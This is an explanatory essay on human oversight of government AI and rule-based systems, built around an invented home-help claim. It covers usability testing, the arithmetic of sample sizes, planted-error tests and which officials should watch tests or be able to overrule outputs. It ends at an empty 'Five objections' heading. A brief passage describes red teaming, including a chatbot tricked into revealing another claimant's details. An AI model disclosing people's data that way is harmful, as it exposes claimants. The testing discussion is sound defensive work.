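# Human oversight of government AI: who should watch citizens try a system before launch, and who should be able to overrule it

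## How a system's output becomes a decision about a person, and who is involved

Public agencies use computer systems to work out payments, rank applicants, flag suspected fraud, summarise interviews and answer questions from the public. Human oversight means the arrangements for people to check, correct and, where necessary, switch off these systems. Some of the systems learn from data or generate text, and most people would call those AI. Many others simply apply rules that a programmer has turned into code, but either kind can leave an eligible person without help.

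Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, lists the uses of automated systems in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). A system can make a decision, recommend one to an official, support the official with commentary on law or policy, produce a summary or preliminary assessment, or help to find facts, for instance by matching data. The computer takes the official's place only in the first use. In the others it delivers an *output*: a score, a class, a recommendation, a summary or an answer. A *decision* is the act that has a legal or practical effect on a person. An authorised official takes it, or someone else takes it in that official's name.

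### One claim for home help

Joan Pryor, an invented claimant, is 81 and lives alone. She fell last winter. On good days she can wash and dress, but on bad days she stays in bed until a neighbour comes. Her country's home-help agency uses a system that sorts claimants into five classes, each with a fixed number of weekly hours of help. An accurate account of her life would put her in class 4, which provides nine hours.

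The online application form includes the question "Are you able to wash yourself?", which she can answer only yes or no. She ticks yes, which is true on most mornings. Although nobody has lied or mistyped anything, her file is already wrong because it leaves out the mornings when she can't.

A caseworker, the front-line official who handles her case, telephones her and types in the rest. The system also draws a household record from another agency, which still lists her husband, who died in the spring. Typing errors, outdated records and matches to the wrong person all enter at this step. The system then uses these data to place her in class 2, which means three hours a week. The calculation could also be wrong, for example if a programmer gave falls too few points, but here it is correct and the fault is in the data.

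The class now appears on the caseworker's screen. He remembers the neighbour, and the pause before Pryor said that she could manage. He may assume that the form covered these details, or he may doubt the class but find no field in which to say so. He forwards the claim to the delegate, the official whom the law or the agency head has empowered to grant home help. She has forty claims to get through that afternoon, and her screen shows the class and the hours but not the caseworker's notes. She clicks to approve the claim, and that click is the decision. If she had used her authority to replace class 2 with class 4, she would have overridden the output. An official can override an output in several ways, but always before the decision takes effect.

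The agency then sends a notice, which software generates from a template. It states three hours "based on your assessed needs" and doesn't mention a second adult in the household. A notice can misstate the decision, and even an accurate one can leave out the one fact the claimant would have corrected. If Pryor asks for a review in time, another official reconsiders the decision. If that official only runs the same data through the same system, the result will be class 2 again.

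### Three kinds of system

Pryor's agency could have bought something quite different and still called it by the same name. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide government systems into five categories by what each allows officials and citizens to do, such as inspect the logic or contest the result. For a claim like hers, three kinds are enough: fixed rules in code, statistical models that predict or rank, and language models that answer in free text. (Their remaining category, agentic systems, covers software that pursues a goal through a series of actions. They regard it as still in its infancy in government.)

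The points system above uses fixed rules, and scholars disagree about whether to call this kind of system AI. An expert can trace its result back to a line of code, though thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy that programmers had distorted in the coding. A rule can also become outdated. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute headed its notice of the report, *Automation*, with a remark that the law had changed but the system had not. A faulty rule quickly affects everyone it covers, which is why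 OPC lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

A statistical model derives its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case to estimate a probability. Auditors can read these weights, but they cannot usefully read those of a deep neural network, so they have to test its behaviour from outside. If Pryor's agency used a model to predict her hours from what similar people had needed in the past, the prediction might be good on average but wrong for her, and the caseworker would have no broken rule to point to.

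A language model's errors appear as ordinary sentences. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through city regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. In the home-help agency, such a model might summarise the telephone call and write "manages washing independently" when nobody had said so. British social work already has this problem. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils about AI transcription tools and found that their views varied widely on the tools' accuracy and on responsibility for oversight. The campaign group CARE (2026), writing about the same research, mentions erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. An invented sentence in a record is harder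 to spot than an odd score, because the next official to open the file reads it as a colleague's observation.

### When an output counts as a decision

Under Australian law, there is generally no decision until a person has made up their mind. The Federal Court of Australia applied that idea strictly in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and had asked the office to waive the interest. An officer keyed data into a letter template but did not read the letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 as a lump sum "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more.

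Two of the three judges accepted his reading of the letter but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, officials should not be able to disown an apparent decision by citing their private thoughts, and the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to systems that work without human mental input. The majority thought such a situation would seldom arise, but he doubted that. The requirement of human thought left the citizen worse off here, even though it sounds like a protection. However, the case concerned only one statutory power, and the software was a mail template, which is far from AI.

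Parliament can legislate for a different result. OPC advises that an agency needs express legal authority for a system to make a decision itself under legislation, and that the law must name a person, by position, who bears ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister, a senior figure such as the agency head, or, where the agency is a separate legal person, the agency itself. The law usually treats the system's decision as that person's own.

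An output can also become a decision through habit. The leading authority comes from the private sector. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered credit scores from SCHUFA, a German agency. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant could not get an explanation of the score's logic, because SCHUFA would not have to provide one and the bank would be unable to.

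It is less certain how far this carries over to a public agency. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, stressed that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The judges were also troubled by the gap between two organisations, which does not exist when one agency both scores and decides. But in practice, if the delegate approves whatever class the system has calculated, claimants still get the system's answer under her name. A high rate of agreement does not prove that this is happening, because the outputs may be right. To find out, one would have to look at the claims in which the output was wrong and the delegate had the means to see it.

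### The people around the claim

Titles differ between governments, and one person may fill several of these posts. In Pryor's agency they fall out as follows.

| Who | Part in Joan Pryor's claim |
|---|---|
| Minister | Answers to parliament for the agency; will probably never see the claim |
| Agency head | Holds the legal power to grant home help and delegates it |
| Official who signs the launch | Made the recorded choice to use the system on the public |
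| Service owner (or product owner) | Runs the service and its system; can change the form or the points |
| Chief AI officer | Sets the agency's standards for AI; may have no say here if the agency does not count fixed rules as AI |
| Caseworker | Gathers the facts, keys them in, sees the output first |
| Delegate | Decides the claim |
| Vendor | Built the software and maintains it under contract |
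| Ombudsman | Investigates complaints from outside; usually recommends and cannot order |
| Court | Can set an unlawful decision aside |

Australian agencies that buy a system from a vendor keep the risks that come with it and also have to manage a contract, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Automated Decision-making* (2025). With language models, the chain of organisations involved gets longer, because the company that trained the model may have no relationship with either the agency or its vendor.

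### Accountability, and three things that resemble it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability more narrowly than officials and policy papers do, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences can be informal, such as a damaged career, and another body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

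The definition excludes many practices that are called accountability. Publishing the points table is transparency, but nobody has had to justify anything unless a particular forum examines it. Inviting pensioners to comment on the form is participation, because their comments inform the design beforehand, whereas accountability requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct afterwards.

Accountability is also different from doing the task, having authority and being legally liable, and in Pryor's claim a different person holds each. The caseworker did the task, and the delegate had the authority to decide. The service owner is the accountable owner, the one named official who must explain the system's results. In this case she explains them to the agency head, who can question her and remove her from the post. The agency head is legally liable, meaning subject to a court's orders,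 because this country's law treats every home-help decision as the agency head's own. The roles were similarly split in Pintarich's case. He sued the Deputy Commissioner, whose name was on the letter, and not the officer who had produced it.

Problems start when the four are separated and nobody notices. The delegate can give Pryor nine hours but cannot change the form that misled her. That is up to the service owner, who has no power over her claim. People can also be mistaken about their own authority. The officer in *Pintarich* had full legal power to waive the interest but believed that anything above $75,000 had to go to a more senior colleague. And when a forum asks who is responsible, it may find that so many people contributed to the result that no one of them seems to have caused it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

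An agency in this position must decide who should watch members of the public try the system before it goes live, and who should have the power and the duty to overrule it when its output is wrong. Pryor's case shows why these questions belong together. In an observed user test, someone from the intended public attempts a real task while others watch without helping. If a few people of her age tried the form, one of them would probably tick yes to the washing question and then, talking it over, describe a morning spent in bed. The agency could then fix the question for everyone. The same test would very likely have missed the record that still listed her husband, because that error was only in her file and surfaced only when her claim was processed. When testing misses an error, an official can still look at class 2, hear about the neighbour, and record class 4 instead.

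## What watching a citizen try the system shows that other tests do not

Joan Pryor's form would pass most of the checks a software team runs before launch. The page loads, the database stores her "yes", and the points add up. The fault is in how honest people answer the washing question, and the agency can only see that by watching them fill in the form.

That is the job of an observed user test, which British officials call moderated usability testing. The British government's guide, *Using moderated usability testing*, says sessions usually last 30 to 60 minutes and tells researchers to explain at the start that they are testing the service, not the person.

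### One session at the home-help agency

Suppose the agency tests its form before launch and recruits Edwin Marsh, another invented claimant. He is 78, and arthritis keeps him in bed on some mornings. The guide asks for actual or likely users, so a colleague's healthy father would not do. Recruitment can easily favour confident users. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) draws on interviews about a language-model assistant with ten people who had applied for or received SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The researchers recruited them through a Reddit forum, which was unlikely to reach people who can't manage an online form. On average, the participants rated their own digital literacy at 4 out of 5.

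The researcher tells Marsh, "You would like some help at home. Please use this to ask for it." She doesn't mention washing or bad days, because a task that hints at the answer spoils the test. Marsh answers from his own life. The guide prefers real data where the agency can keep them secure, since people who play a character engage less and uncover fewer problems. A character sheet that read "you cannot wash on bad mornings" would do even more harm here, because its writer would already have done the hard part for Marsh by turning circumstances that vary into a yes or no answer.

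Marsh thinks aloud while the researcher mostly keeps quiet. *Advice for better moderated usability testing* (2019), from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), says she should not correct him, show surprise, or even say "yes" or "right", which he might take as approval. If he falls silent for 15 to 20 seconds, she may ask what he is thinking. Home Office Digital's *Using cooperative usability testing with our expert users* (2022) warns that conversation during a task makes the findings less reliable, because nobody will be asking people questions when they use the real system. So when Marsh says "Do they mean every day?", she asks what he would do if he were alone. He shrugs and ticks yes. If he had got completely stuck, the guide would have let her help him so that the session could go on, but her notes would have had to show that he did not manage that step by himself.

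The observers write down what they see and hear and leave interpretation for later, as Somerset Council's *Observing user research* recommends. They write "Asked if it meant every day, then ticked yes" rather than "found the question confusing". They record whether Marsh finished, how long he took, what he misread, whether he gave up, and whether he was sure of something that was wrong. Marsh finishes in 16 minutes and says, "Well, that's told them everything." The researcher then asks him about last week, and he describes getting up at noon on Tuesday. His remark is the most useful line in the notes because it shows he was sure he had told them everything when he hadn't. An agency that counted only completion and time would record his test as a success.

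A session reveals a problem only if the participant runs into it and the observer realises that this has happened, as Nielsen and Landauer (1993) pointed out in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. An observer who doesn't know that class 2 means three hours a week might see nothing wrong in a ticked box, so it matters who attends.

### Six tests with different blind spots

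Agencies run other checks, some with confusingly similar names. In user acceptance testing, for instance, the "user" is usually a member of staff. The table applies each check to home help. Some rows assume the agency has added a chatbot to answer claimants' questions.

| Test | What happens | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed user test | Likely claimants attempt the task while others watch | Marsh's yes to the washing question | An outdated household record in one claimant's file |
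| User acceptance testing | Staff check the software against its specification | An answer that vanishes when the user goes back a page | The washing question, which matches the specification exactly |
| Accuracy test on stored cases | Developers run cases with known answers through the system | A programmer's mistake that gives falls too few points | Facts that claimants never entered |
| Adversarial testing, or red teaming | Specialists try to make the system misbehave | A chatbot that reveals another claimant's details to a trickster | A wrong answer to an honest, muddled question |
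| Public consultation | The agency publishes its plans and invites comments | A class system with no place for conditions that come and go | A button that people overlook when they fill in the form |
| Live trial | The agency uses the system on real claims before full launch | Household records that are months out of date | A wrong answer that the claimant believes and never reports |

Accuracy tests on stored cases produce a single percentage, which makes them easy to quote. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to several language models and compared the replies with official sources, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Many replies were correct, but the models rarely admitted to not knowing. Claude Opus 5, the leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*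 in October 2026, scored 76.93% on questions about SNAP. A team can repeat such a test whenever it changes the model, and can cover far more questions than it could in observed sessions. But the people who write the questions usually know which facts matter, unlike Marsh, who did not know that his Tuesday mattered.

A live trial comes closer to an observed test, because real people use the system for their own purposes. It can also last long enough to show what happens once the novelty wears off. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which usage tended to decline, something a one-hour session could not have shown. Trials can also be very large, like the Australian one that included 22,002 home-care assessments. But they mostly collect what people submit, and Marsh would have submitted a tidy, complete and misleading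 form. If a trial's outputs are used in real decisions, people may also lose help because of an error.

### When the answer depends on how the citizen asks

Under fixed rules, two people who tick the same boxes are put in the same class. A language model takes whatever the citizen types, so its output can also depend on their wording and what they leave out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in medicine.

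The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written accounts of a medical problem, drawn from a set of ten. Each participant had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

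When researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

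The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information; in seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, roughly twice as often as participants included one in their final answer, which means many people saw a relevant suggestion but didn't use it. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. In an extreme case, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

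Bean and his colleagues then asked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to scenarios in which the people using them scored below 20%. When the team had language models play the patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did. Across scenarios, their scores were unrelated to the human scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. On this evidence, an agency can't predict how Marsh will fare by having a model play the role.

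The study has limits. It tested models from 2024 and presents its results as a lower bound on performance. A newer model that asks better follow-up questions might elicit some of what people leave out, though the study calls it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users. The participants were also acting out scenarios, with every symptom written down for them. Someone who is really ill has to work out what counts as a symptom, which may be harder, but also has more reason to take care. Nobody sat with the participants, so the transcripts record what they typed but little of what they thought. These limits do not justify judging a system by how it performs without users, because the models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher at identifying conditions than people using them did.

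### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website. Before launching the chatbot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots, which it called the government's biggest public test of generative AI to date. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and 641 people asked 2,670 in a four-week pilot inside the GOV.UK app. As part of the web pilot, researchers also ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each and had 15 people keep diaries. For the app, they observed 12 people from three user groups.

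The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during development. Experts and automated tools marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every standard that applies to published guidance. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. GDS also brought in red teams, including the UK's AI Security Institute. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply, all of which failed, according to GDS.

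On the web, some people phrased ordinary questions in ways that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then had the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and at the time of the post it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. People writing a specification would probably not have predicted those phrasings, because they already know the official terms.

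There is less published evidence on how people understood the answers. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study lists only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. The post gives no completion rate for the timed tasks and no count of how often people noticed a wrong answer. It reports that users appreciated the links for checking an answer at its source, but they may have appreciated the links without opening them.

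After a quiet release on 26 March 2026, GDS officially launched the chatbot in the app on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If one answer in ten fell short, as in testing, up to 1,500 answers had something missing or wrong. GDS planned to start testing the chatbot on the website later in the year.

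The minister for digital government said that officials had tested the government's new AI chatbot "to essentially destruction". Dan Neidle, a tax expert, then asked it whether a £1,000 rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, LBC reported in *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. In fact, parents lose eligibility at £100,000. Neidle spotted the error because he already knew the rule, but a parent who has to ask would not know it, and the fluent reply would give her no reason to be suspicious.

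GDS's safeguard for that parent is the link to the official page. But Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reported that the Android app launched with a known fault. People who navigate with an external keyboard, as some disabled users do, could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers, so the safeguard did not work for them. An accuracy score would not detect this, because the text of the answer is the same. Watching one such user try the chatbot on her own device would very probably have revealed the fault as soon as she tried to check something.

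### Putting wrong answers into the test

If a system is right nine times out of ten, most observed sessions will show people reading correct answers and looking satisfied, with good reason. Researchers will learn almost nothing about how people respond to wrong answers, so they have to add errors deliberately to test whether people notice them.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that agencies could adapt. The researchers gave 45 multiple-choice questions each to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for SNAP but do not decide claims. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, though no chatbot was running. The researchers had written one right and one wrong suggestion for every question and had experts verify them. By choosing which one each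 person saw, they could set the chatbot's apparent accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds.

A test with citizens could work the same way. The home-help agency might prepare two replies to "Does it count if I can wash on some days?", one correct and one wrong, but equally fluent and polite. Each participant would get one of them, and observers would watch whether people follow the link, ask again, or carry on. The test needs correct replies too, because a person who distrusts everything will seem to notice every error. Gosciak and colleagues found plenty of misplaced distrust. Even when all the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right.

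Before participants leave, the researcher has to tell them which answers were wrong, or the test itself will misinform them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), for example, participants rated a chatbot's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again. Ratings are useful, but what people do next is better evidence, because someone can give an answer a middling trust score and still act on it.

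Planted errors are useful for rule-based systems too. The agency could show participants a notice with a class that is too low and ask what they would do about it. Pryor's notice did not mention the second adult on her file, so a participant in her position would have nothing to object to, however carefully they read it. The agency would then need to fix the notice.

Studies that test benefit applicants themselves in this way are hard to find. Gosciak and colleagues chose caseworkers partly because trained people can stop a bad answer before it reaches a client. Propel, whose app shows Americans their SNAP balance, did try a chatbot on about 1,000 recipients whose payment had not arrived. It reports in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that 53% of those eligible used the help on offer. Users had their benefits restored modestly faster and more often than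 a randomised control group. That is the outcome that matters most to a claimant, and few tests measure it. But the account is the company's own, and it omits effect sizes, how often the chatbot was wrong and what people did when it was.

### How many people an agency needs to watch

Suppose that a problem affects a share *p* of the people who might use the system. The chance that one randomly chosen participant does not run into it is 1 − *p*. If the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* participants all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore

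1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The 31% figure comes from Nielsen and Landauer, who fitted this curve to eleven studies of office software, telephone banking and similar products. In five studies researchers watched users, and in six specialists inspected the design. On average, one participant or specialist revealed 31% of the problems in a product, but the figure ranged from 12% to 58%. They did not propose a universal number of users. In their worked examples, testing paid for itself up to 7 users on a small project and 20 on a very large one. The popular rule that five users are enough comes from a later column by Nielsen (2000), who also advised testing three or four people from each group when the groups differ.

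Critics have challenged the rule that five users will find 85% of usability problems. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random sets of five from them. Some sets had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. With ten people the worst set found 80%, and with twenty, 95%. An agency that runs only five sessions can't tell whether it has found nearly all the problems or just over half. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the rule is often misread, and that the 85% figure applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks that the researchers set.

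The average also hides how much problems differ in frequency. If half the problems in a form affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%, the mean is 31%, and the rule predicts that five people will reveal 84% of the problems. They will actually reveal about 61%, including nearly all the common ones but under a quarter of the rare ones. In public services the rare problems often affect the people with the most to lose, such as claimants who use a screen reader or have just been widowed.

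The agency can raise *p* by choosing whom it recruits. A fault that affects 1% of all claimants may affect most of those who navigate by keyboard, and three sessions with keyboard users will probably find it. It would take nearly 300 sessions with randomly chosen claimants to offer about the same assurance. However, this only works for groups that somebody has thought of. The chance of finding a problem also depends on the observers. If they recognise only half of the problems that participants run into, the effective *p* for a problem that affects 31% of participants is 15.5%, and the chance of finding it in five sessions falls from 84% to 57%.

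The same arithmetic shows why planting errors helps. Say a chatbot answers one question in ten wrongly, and half the people who get a wrong answer believe it. If each participant asks one question, a session has a 5% chance of showing someone misled, and five sessions have a 23% chance. If the agency deliberately gives every participant a wrong answer, those chances rise to 50% and 97%. The agency still needs the accuracy test to learn how often the chatbot is wrong in normal use, because planted errors can't show that.

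A single session can prove that a problem exists. Once the observers have seen Marsh tick yes and then heard about his Tuesday, the agency doesn't need a larger sample to justify rewriting the question. But a handful of sessions can't show that a problem is absent or measure how common it is. If five people get through without trouble, the agency can be 95% confident only that a given problem would affect no more than about 45% of users. After twelve clean sessions, the number GDS observed for the app, the limit is about 22%, and after 99 it is about 3%. These limits assume that the participants resemble the public and that the observers miss nothing. To find out whether the new wording works, the agency has to recruit new participants, because Marsh now knows what the question is for.

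## Who should be in the room when citizens try it

Edwin Marsh's remark about getting up at noon is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the form. The researcher who heard it can't rewrite an official form or postpone a launch on her own authority. Usually she writes a report and hopes the right people read it. The alternative is to have some of those people watch Marsh themselves.

### Seven people who might watch

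| Who watches | What they would learn from Marsh's session | What they could change | Their interest in a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | How he misread the question, and why | The next test and the wording of the report | Small, though she needs the team's goodwill |
| Service owner | Which part of her form failed | The form and the points, within her budget and deadline | Large, because it is her service |
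| Official who signs the launch | That a satisfied user can end up with too little help | Whether and when the system goes live | Large: a delay looks bad now, a failure looks worse later |
| Minister | Much the same, with less idea of how typical it is | The date, the budget, sometimes the law | Large, especially after a public promise |
| Caseworker | What he left out, because she hears such accounts every day | Little before launch; her own questions to claimants afterwards | Mixed: better files, but perhaps fears for her job |
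| Vendor | Where the software confuses people | The code, if the contract covers the work | Payment or renewal may depend on it |
| Independent assessor | Whether the team tested fairly and understood what it saw | Nothing directly, but may refuse to pass the service | None, if the team neither pays nor appoints the assessor |

Several of these people can watch at once over a video link. The researcher has to be there to run the session. A caseworker who has heard many people say "I manage" would probably suspect Marsh's omission before he mentioned Tuesday. The vendor's programmers can fix small faults the same day, but the vendor shouldn't write up the results if its payment depends on them. According to GDS's *How to be a better user researcher* (2014), researchers in the British government were working hard to get developers, designers, product and service managers and policy colleagues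 into the lab.

In Britain, independent assessors' main job is to question the team. *What happens at a service assessment* describes a panel that normally includes a lead assessor, a user researcher, a designer and a technical lead, and that sits for about four hours. The Department for Education's *Assess a service* tells assessors that they will listen to the team talk through its service, so they would hear about Marsh only if the team told them. Assessors can still be demanding. One panel rated a service for proving benefit entitlement red for simplicity, partly because too few people had gone through it unaided. *Get a Proof of Benefit Letter beta assessment report* records only 227 requests.

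Assessors may also know the standard better than they know the service. Sam Roots, who had led several teams through assessment, complained in a comment on GDS's *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026) that some assessors blindly applied thresholds that made no sense for niche services.

### The argument for the official who signs the launch

It is easy to justify inviting the service owner, who can act on most of what she sees. The official who signs the launch is further from the work and busier. The argument for having that official watch goes like this:

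1. Written summaries soften failure.
2. Only someone who can delay the launch can act on a failure.
3. Whoever answers for the outcome should have seen the failure at first hand.
4. Therefore, the official who signs the launch should watch members of the public try the system.

A finding can be softened without anyone lying, because each shorter version is still roughly true. The observers wrote down exactly what Marsh said and ticked. In the research report, this becomes "some users interpreted the washing question inconsistently". By the launch meeting, it is one of six "minor content issues" to fix after release.

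The best-known case is the US Department of Veterans Affairs' online application for health care, an ordinary form with no AI in it. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, describes it in *Recoding America* (2023). The form worked only with particular versions of Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. The department's computers had the right versions, so officials who tried the form at their desks had no trouble. A government design team filmed a veteran trying and failing to get through it, then showed the film to senior officials. Resistance to replacing the form gave way, and the department launched a new one in 2016.

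That story supports the claim about summaries, but it doesn't show that anyone has to be in the room, because the officials watched a film. People also retell it because the film worked, and books leave out the films that changed nobody's mind. A film can exaggerate problems as easily as a report can soften them, because a researcher who wants a delay can pick the worst three minutes from twelve sessions. An official who wants to avoid both distortions should watch whole sessions, live or recorded.

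The premise about delay holds only for failures that the team can't fix in time, which are the ones that matter most here. The service owner could reword the washing question in an afternoon. But suppose the new question lets people answer "on some days", and the points table has no value for that answer. Somebody has to decide how many points it is worth, get approval and run the tests again, with nine days to go. The service owner can now only ask for more time, which the official who signs can grant.

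HealthCare.gov shows what can happen when nobody uses that power. The US government's website for buying health insurance opened on 1 October 2013, and only six people managed to enrol on the first day. Contractors told Congress that testing of the whole system had started only in the final two weeks before launch. In a 2016 case study, the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services mainly blamed the lack of clear leadership at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge. CMS made decisions late and failed to recognise how bad the problems had become, despite receiving 18 documented warnings over about two years.

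The case is better evidence for giving one official the power to delay a launch than for having that official watch people try to enrol. Watching might have helped, since a person stuck halfway through an application is harder to explain away than a line in a risk report. But no one was clearly responsible for acting on the written warnings, and a session could have failed for the same reason. Part of the failure also came from the number of visitors, which a session with one participant can't reproduce.

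It also matters when officials watch. In her testimony to the US Senate, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, Pahlka (2024) contrasts government IT projects, which consult customers at the end, with product teams that involve them throughout. An official who first watches in the last week and sees a serious fault has to choose between a bad launch and an expensive delay. If she had watched a prototype four months earlier, the same fault might have taken an afternoon to fix.

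The claim that whoever answers for the outcome should have seen the failure is a moral one. Watching can't be a condition of being answerable, because senior officials answer for a great deal that they never see. The head of the home-help agency is legally responsible for every award and could not watch each one, and relying on competent advice is normal and often wise. But watching does change what an official can say afterwards. If she saw Marsh tick yes, she can't tell an ombudsman that nobody knew, and she has to explain why she launched anyway. That also gives a cautious official a good reason to stay away, so an agency that wants her there has to make attendance a duty and record it.

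Even if all three premises are true, the argument has a gap. The premises concern two roles, the person who can delay the launch and the person who answers for the outcome, but the conclusion assumes that one official fills both. In Joan Pryor's agency, the service owner answers for the system's results and someone else signs off on the launch. The agency can either give both jobs to one person or have both people watch. If only the service owner watches, she may see a serious failure but have no power to delay the launch. If only the other official watches, she will have to rely on a summary when she later explains the results.

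### Exposure hours

No controlled study appears to have shown that a service turns out better when a senior official watches people use it. The closest evidence concerns design teams. Jared Spool, an American usability specialist, reported in *Exposure Hours Drive UX Innovation* (2011) that each member of a successful design team spent at least two hours every six weeks watching real users try the team's own design or a competitor's.

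In *Fast Path to a Great UX*, Spool called these exposure hours the closest thing to a silver bullet that his firm had found. He found that teams that ran a study once a year or less struggled almost as much as teams that did no research. One team of ten visited users 12 times and came back with 350 quick fixes.

This is a consultancy's experience with teams it knew or worked with, and it can't separate the effect of watching from other things those teams did well. A team that finds two hours every six weeks to watch may just have better managers. A list of 350 fixes shows that people noticed many problems, but not how much the product improved. It's also unclear from the rule whether watching would help someone who only signs off on the launch, since she won't be redesigning anything.

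The frequency is the most useful part of the rule for an agency. If yearly studies do little for designers, one ceremonial visit before launch probably does little for an official. British government researchers adopted the rule. GDS's *Have you had your recommended dose of research* (2014) told everyone in the team to observe research for two hours every six weeks and quoted a content designer who found that watching users "really focuses the mind".

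According to Userbrain's summary in *Watch test videos as a team*, Spool also thought that watching directly was better than relying on a specialist's documents and videos. The example of the veterans' form suggests the opposite. Perhaps a film is enough to convince a doubter that a problem exists, while designers need long exposure to users to learn how to solve it, but nobody seems to have tested that either.

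An agency with many launches could run the missing experiment by choosing at random the launches for which the signing official watches citizens try the system beforehand. It would then compare launches with and without the official watching, counting the serious faults teams fix before release and the claimants who later succeed in a review. With ten launches a year, an agency would take a long time to learn anything, so a department or a whole government would have to pool its results.

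### Five objections

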